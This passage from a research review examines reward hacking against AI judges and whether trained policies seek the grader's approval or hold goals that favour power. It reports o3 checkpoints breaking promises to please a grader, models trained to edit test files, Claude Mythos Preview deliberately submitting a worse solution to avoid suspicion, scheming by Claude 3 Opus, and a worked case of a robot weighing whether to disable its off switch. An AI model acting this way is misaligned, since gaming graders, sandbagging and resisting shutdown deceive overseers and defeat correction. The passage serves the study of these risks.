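In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to improve the judge by having a second player argue against the policy's answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In debate training, a single network played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the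 remaining share. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to calculate the reward.

Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the true answers. With a critic, this correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent for a policy trained on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the ordinary judge and training on the key. The stability is more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

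In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary published under the same title, report that even in short critiques Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. They also found that a policy trained directly on the judge's scores learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong enough optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. GPT-OSS-120B's steady record in the rubric experiment doesn't refute this, since longer training might still have found a weakness.

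Debate can keep a policy accurate without giving it accuracy as a goal, because it prevents many exploits from increasing reward. The network that wrote accurate solutions as Alice also tried to bully the judge as Bob, which is consistent with a policy that does whatever wins in each role. However, one version of Bob's prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution, so some of the one-sided arguing may have come from following the prompt.

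### Planting two opposed beliefs

Rescoring a policy's answers can't show what the policy believed about its judge, so Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed those beliefs. Stating a new grading rule in the prompt, as in the test suggested for SIMA 2, would have been simpler, but capable models may not believe such a message or may recognize it as a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model decided to follow the users' preference instead of the grader's because it thought graders would reward this.

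The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of made-up news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents that all treated a false claim as true. Marks and colleagues had used a similar method to teach a model about judges' biases. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the trained model had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

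Planting a single belief gave misleading results. A model that learns the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) may use them more often because it seeks reward, or because it infers that users like them too. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using list comprehensions after reading that EU law favoured them, because it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law.

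One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If both copies use the style they believe the grader prefers, a wish to serve users can't explain their choice.

To compare the copies, the researchers used log-odds. If a model uses list comprehensions in a share p of its programs, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds gap is:

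log-odds when the grader prefers the feature − log-odds when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds help when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 98 to 99 percent is only one point, but it halves the number of exceptions, and log-odds count it as a larger change than a rise from 50 to 60 percent. (The researchers adjust the rates slightly so that a rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent doesn't give an infinite value.)

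The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the version trained to please the grader used list comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think it had learned its target less thoroughly, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. A change between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the result for one version.

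### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three features of programming style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU regulations. The four authorities form six pairs, and testing each pair with three features in two directions required fine-tuning 36 copies of each checkpoint.

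Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whichever authority the researchers set against it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

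The promise task concerns something more serious than programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The last column gives the log-odds gap calculated from the rounded rates.

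| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before any of this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, which suggests that it already expected such a grader. It broke fewer promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply more dishonest than the early checkpoint. A second task, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

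In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leadership counts a broken promise as a failure. After reasoning that the grader probably runs tests on the code, it makes a promise and breaks it.

On these tasks, the late checkpoint meets the definition of a reward-seeking policy, because its beliefs about what earns reward strongly affected its behavior. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have responded to documents about a grader. The result is also evidence against the view that the model had internalized its original graders' criteria, since it readily followed new ones.

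However, the experiment doesn't separate a judge's criteria from its verdicts. The documents describe what the grader rewards, so a model whose goal is to meet the grader's standard and one whose goal is only a high score would both follow them. Telling these models apart would require documents describing a grader that is instructed to reward honesty but gives higher scores to something else.

The evidence is also limited because its graders don't closely resemble a language model applying a written rubric. The documents on programming style describe an automated code grader for tasks with checkable answers, and the model in the selected transcript was thinking about tests. A policy might track test results in this way and still respond to a prompted judge out of habit, or the reverse.

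The checkpoints had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. All the results come from one training run, and nearly all the tasks were short coding problems. The promise task closely resembled situations in the documents. On some tasks, the fine-tuned models often failed to recall the planted beliefs, so a small gap may reflect failed recall rather than indifference to the grader. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, which makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

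### Models trained to cheat on tests

If the heuristic view is right, a policy that has learned one exploit won't respond to new information about what its judge accepts. Højmark and colleagues could test this on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The planted documents were about programming style and never mentioned this exploit.

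The table shows how far list comprehension use in short Python tasks moved towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three authorities set against the grader.

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

gpt-oss-120b changed how it builds lists when it learned what a grader prefers, which a habit of editing test files would not explain. Its training seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to do what graders reward. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed much less, and on the promise task its gaps in programming style were small or negative. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

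Similar training on the same kind of exploit therefore produced a strong general tendency in one model and a weak one in the other. The documents may have suited Kimi K2.5 less well, because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership. That could explain its small gaps, but not why its gap on the short Python tasks grew after the training.

### Looking for the grader inside the model

A model can think about a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. On another set of tests, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Anthropic has looked for thinking about graders in its models' internal activity.

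Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it never put into words. This awareness of a grader increased during training, varied across groups of coding tasks, and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic found internal signs of such awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own words mentioned grading.

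To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic used steering, which alters a chosen pattern of internal activity while the model works. Steering against grader awareness changed how Claude Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues, summarizing Anthropic's findings, report that it also lowered the reward the model earned in training. Grader awareness therefore seems to have affected the model's behaviour and helped it score well. Steering can also make a model worse in general, so the lower reward would be stronger evidence that the awareness helped if steering an unrelated pattern equally strongly lowered reward less.

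A model that thinks about its grader sometimes aims for less than the highest score. Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, covered up its access to the right answers to a task. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was trying to avoid being caught by someone who might look at more than the score.

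A model that reasons less about graders in deployment may be doing what its users want, or it may be repeating habits that a grader once rewarded. A measure of grader awareness would give the same result in both cases.

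## What the answers imply for claims about goal-directed AI

Whether a model wants good grades or merely repeats habits that a grader once rewarded matters most for predictions about more capable AI. According to a well-known argument, ordinary machine learning will by default produce agents that seek power:

1. Training selects for policies that pursue a goal.
2. The goal extends beyond the situations the policy met in training.
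3. Most goals of this kind make it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

If all three premises hold, a capable policy with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. Experiments with language-model judges provide evidence mainly about the first two premises.

A goal can extend to new situations, as when a robot clears a kind of table it has never seen, or to later times, as when it cares whether the table will be clear next year. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether models will have goals that outlast the training episode, the period that training directly pressures them to care about. The argument that goal-directed AI would seek power requires goals that extend in both ways, because gaining power takes time and only helps an agent that still cares about the outcome afterwards.

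| What training leaves | 1. Pursuit of a goal | 2. Extends beyond training | 3. Makes power useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's criteria as a goal | Supports | Supports for new situations; for later times, depends on the criteria | Depends on how much the criteria cover |
| Pursuit of the judge's approval | Supports | Supports for new situations, weakens for later times | Only if power can secure approval in time |
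| A bundle of heuristics | Weakens | Weakens | Only for habits that include planning towards an outcome |

A policy can exploit its judge, even deliberately, without having a lasting goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that a reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode would report another copy of itself if that earned a reward, and couldn't do much to take over in an episode of a few actions. The robot policy that opened the wrong drawer supports the argument even less, since it may have had no goal at all.

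According to the essay, reward-seekers are still dangerous. They work hard only on what someone might check, so developers could come to rely on safety research that merely looks good. One copy might pick up a more ambitious goal while working and spread it to other copies through shared memory. A sufficiently capable reward-seeker might also decide that taking control was the surest way to get even a modest reward. All of this is speculative, by the essay's own account, and only the last danger depends directly on a reward-seeker finding power useful.

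Developers usually hope that a model will internalize the judge's criteria, but internalized criteria are also goals, so the argument about power-seeking applies to them too. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith mentions a model that interprets "harmlessness" to include minimizing harm in the distant future. Such a model would have a reason to keep running and gain influence, because it could then prevent more harm. A model whose only goal is to answer the current question accurately would have much less reason to do so.

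A bundle of heuristics can also contain motives that cause trouble in some contexts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and harmlessness in others, but rarely schemed in general. Mallen and Shlegeris add that the model may have cared about both values throughout.

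Agents may also end up with goals for reasons unrelated to a judge's rewards. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that plan and pursue outcomes because such agents are useful. Many useful tasks are short, but a user might ask an agent to help a company grow over the next five years. Such an instruction could give the agent a long-term goal even if training against judges had left it with only habits.

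### Useful power and power worth seeking

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The paper argues that the strength of both claims depends on which goals such agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

Suppose the table-clearing robot has internalized the judge's criteria as goals. It expects to finish 95 percent of the time, because people occasionally switch it off halfway. Disabling the switch would raise this to 99 percent if nobody noticed, but if people catch the robot tampering, they will shut it down and the table will stay full. With a 30 percent chance of being caught, a robot that tampers finishes only about 69 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.99), so it should leave the switch alone. Even though a working switch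 is an obstacle to its goal, the robot has a reason to disable it only if the chance of being caught is below about 4 percent.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay generalizes this comparison. Whether an AI goes "rogue" depends on how good its best ordinary option is, how much it would gain from power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to get power. The classic argument can largely skip these questions because it assumes an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. The risk of failure would then hardly matter, so even a small benefit from power could be enough. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that such an AI could emerge if capabilities advance very fast, but thinks this may be avoidable.

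Academic work on the third premise is similarly cautious. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth but may not predict much. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results about power-seeking. One of the models he criticizes is by Alex Turner and colleagues.

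### Goals as predictions of behaviour

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as pursuing a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome. They then imagine agents that pursue this goal with varying competence. For a single decision, an imagined agent chooses each action with probability:

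P(action) = exp(c × expected utility of the action) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and c sets the agent's competence. At c = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as c grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The researchers find the value of c that best predicts the real policy and calculate:

MEG = average log-probability of the policy's actions under this model − average log-probability under random choice

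In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of -0.50. Guessing at random gives -0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position.

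The same formula can roughly compare policies trained with judges. On the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint did what it believed the grader rewarded about 89 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the early one. If the planted belief is treated like the cheese's position, the late checkpoint scores 0.35 and the early one 0.01. When the robot trained against Robometer opened one of the two drawers, it opened the middle one 52 percent of the time, which gives a score of about 0.001.

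The drawer policy may still have had a goal, because it might score well for the goal of opening any drawer. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a low score may only mean that researchers measured the wrong outcome. A high score can be equally uninformative, because if the "outcome" is the policy's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score.

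They also found that a policy's behaviour can fit a narrower goal than the one its reward describes. In a small grid world, they enlarged the area that counted as the destination and examined the best policy for each size. As the task became easier, the score for the actual reward fell, because doing well was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the policy always went to the nearest squares of the destination, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves much better. A policy can therefore earn the highest possible reward and still appear to have a different goal, even when the reward has no blind spot.

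MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers measure it. The three table-clearing robots moved identically in training, so they would get identical scores there for every candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be one that keeps predicting behaviour when conditions change, but they leave this to future work.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and researchers can always split these goals further. They argue that attempts to detect goals in a network's internal activity face the same problem of separating one goal from a slightly more specific one. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

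The debate about judges can continue despite this objection. The goals "meet the criteria" and "get a yes from the judge" predict different behaviour when the judge has a known blind spot, and an experiment can show which predicts the policy's behaviour better without settling how goal-directed the policy is overall. The objection is a bigger problem for the first premise of the risk argument, which assumes that a policy has a goal without specifying how well that goal has to predict its behaviour.

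### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Goals can also be defined by what happens inside a system. On this definition, a policy pursues a goal if it represents a possible outcome and chooses actions because they lead to it. This requires some way of looking ahead, which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found in an agent that plays Sokoban.

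In their version of this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It could have learned complicated reflexes instead of learning to plan.

Each layer of the agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use a square's numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board, so the network already encoded information about the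 agent's later moves.

These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when the researchers drew them on the board. The agent seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace routes that would not work. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

The researchers then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. While the agent played, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

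| Route changed | Success with trained probes, by layer | Success with random probes, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore influenced what the agent did. The agent also became able to form these plans at around the same point in training that it began to benefit from extra time to think. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning in a fairly small network, so a policy's small size and lack of language don't show that it consists only of reflexes.

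The experiment is weaker evidence about the agent's goal. The agent still solved the level when the researchers steered it onto a longer route, as one would expect if it was aiming to get the boxes onto the targets. But they never changed the destination, and they didn't look for a separate representation of the goal that they could replace. The experiment also had no judge whose verdict could differ from success at the task. Nor does the ability to plan show that an agent has the intended goal, since a CoinRun agent that could plan might have planned a good route to the wrong place.

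The agent also formed plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared, so its planning extended somewhat beyond its training levels. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another game and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban strongly rewards looking ahead, while an agent could do well in CoinRun's training levels by moving right and dealing with each obstacle as it came.

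### Local habits or a unified aim

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives an example that a sceptic can use to explain reward hacking without attributing a general aim to the policy. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Although this system searches for plans that satisfy an explicit objective, they expect a more powerful search to produce plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to find plans to blackmail the hospital or hack the server, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical plans would lead it to give such plans extreme scores.

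The experiments with judges mostly fit this picture. Policies learned to claim expertise, open the wrong drawer and, in NetHack, hallucinate the oracle. None of these exploits required a goal beyond the task. But the hospital system has no beliefs about its classifier, whereas o3 increasingly changed its behaviour to suit what it believed about its grader. The hospital example shows that optimizing against a judge need not lead to scheming, but it doesn't rule it out in a policy that understands why the judge is there.

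Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks will contain a "goal slot", a separate component whose contents developers could swap without changing the rest of the system. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that it doesn't need for its current one, so specializing is usually more efficient.

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, accepts much of this. He compares a network to a bond trader who relies on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours such rules, while pressure to adapt to many different situations favours explicit reasoning about how to reach an outcome. Humans use both rules of thumb and explicit reasoning, and their messy motives don't stop them from seeking power. Showing that a policy has no goal slot therefore doesn't refute the risk argument.

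Carlsmith is also unsure about his own side's assumptions. He considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment could be seriously misguided. A model that earns high reward in training might not act coherently enough in new situations for any description of its goal to be useful.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect new training tasks to strengthen general motives more than separate habits, much as in the toy model of reward-seeking. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns because those patterns help predict many different texts. But they concede that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as software tests and one fixed reward model, in which case one motive for each kind might be enough. Even a new rubric for every question, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' experiment, doesn't by itself favour internalization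 if the same judge scores every answer.

### From embodied learners to language models

The robots and game agents exploited their rewards with no clear sign of a unified aim, and a sceptic might expect the same from language models. This inference is partly sound. If a selector with 24 adjustable numbers can exploit Robometer, exploitation alone can't prove that a language model seeks approval.

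The lack of a unified aim in these controllers doesn't show that language models will lack one too. The controllers trained on a narrow range of tasks, received no information about their judges and couldn't reason in words before acting. Carlsmith and Mallen would not have expected much of a unified aim under these conditions, so its absence is little evidence against their views. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, AlphaStar, an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts flexibly to win but is brittle in other ways, and a schemer would have to be considerably more goal-directed.

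Findings about language models don't automatically apply to robots. The late o3 checkpoint responded to documents about its grader, but a small motor controller can't read documents or represent a grader. The comparison is more reasonable for SIMA 2 or a robot policy built on a language model, since these could do both. Even then, one would have to show that the policy uses its knowledge of the judge when it chooses movements.

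*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that researchers can study language models with methods similar to those they use on small agents. It compares a language-model agent's moves towards a goal in a grid world with the best possible moves, and uses probes to look for maps and plans inside the model. The agent encoded a rough map with its own position and the goal's, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. When it reasoned, its internal activity shifted from spatial information towards choosing the next move. The task set the agent's destination, so the experiment leaves open what goals a judge would instil.

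To generalize a result from one kind of policy to the other, researchers have to show that both share whatever produced it. Exploitation can require only a blind spot and a policy that sometimes finds it by chance. Planning seems to depend more on what the task demands than on whether the policy has a body, since the Sokoban agent learned to plan without any language. An aim directed at the judge also requires a policy that can represent the judge, and training in which representing it earns more reward than separate habits do.
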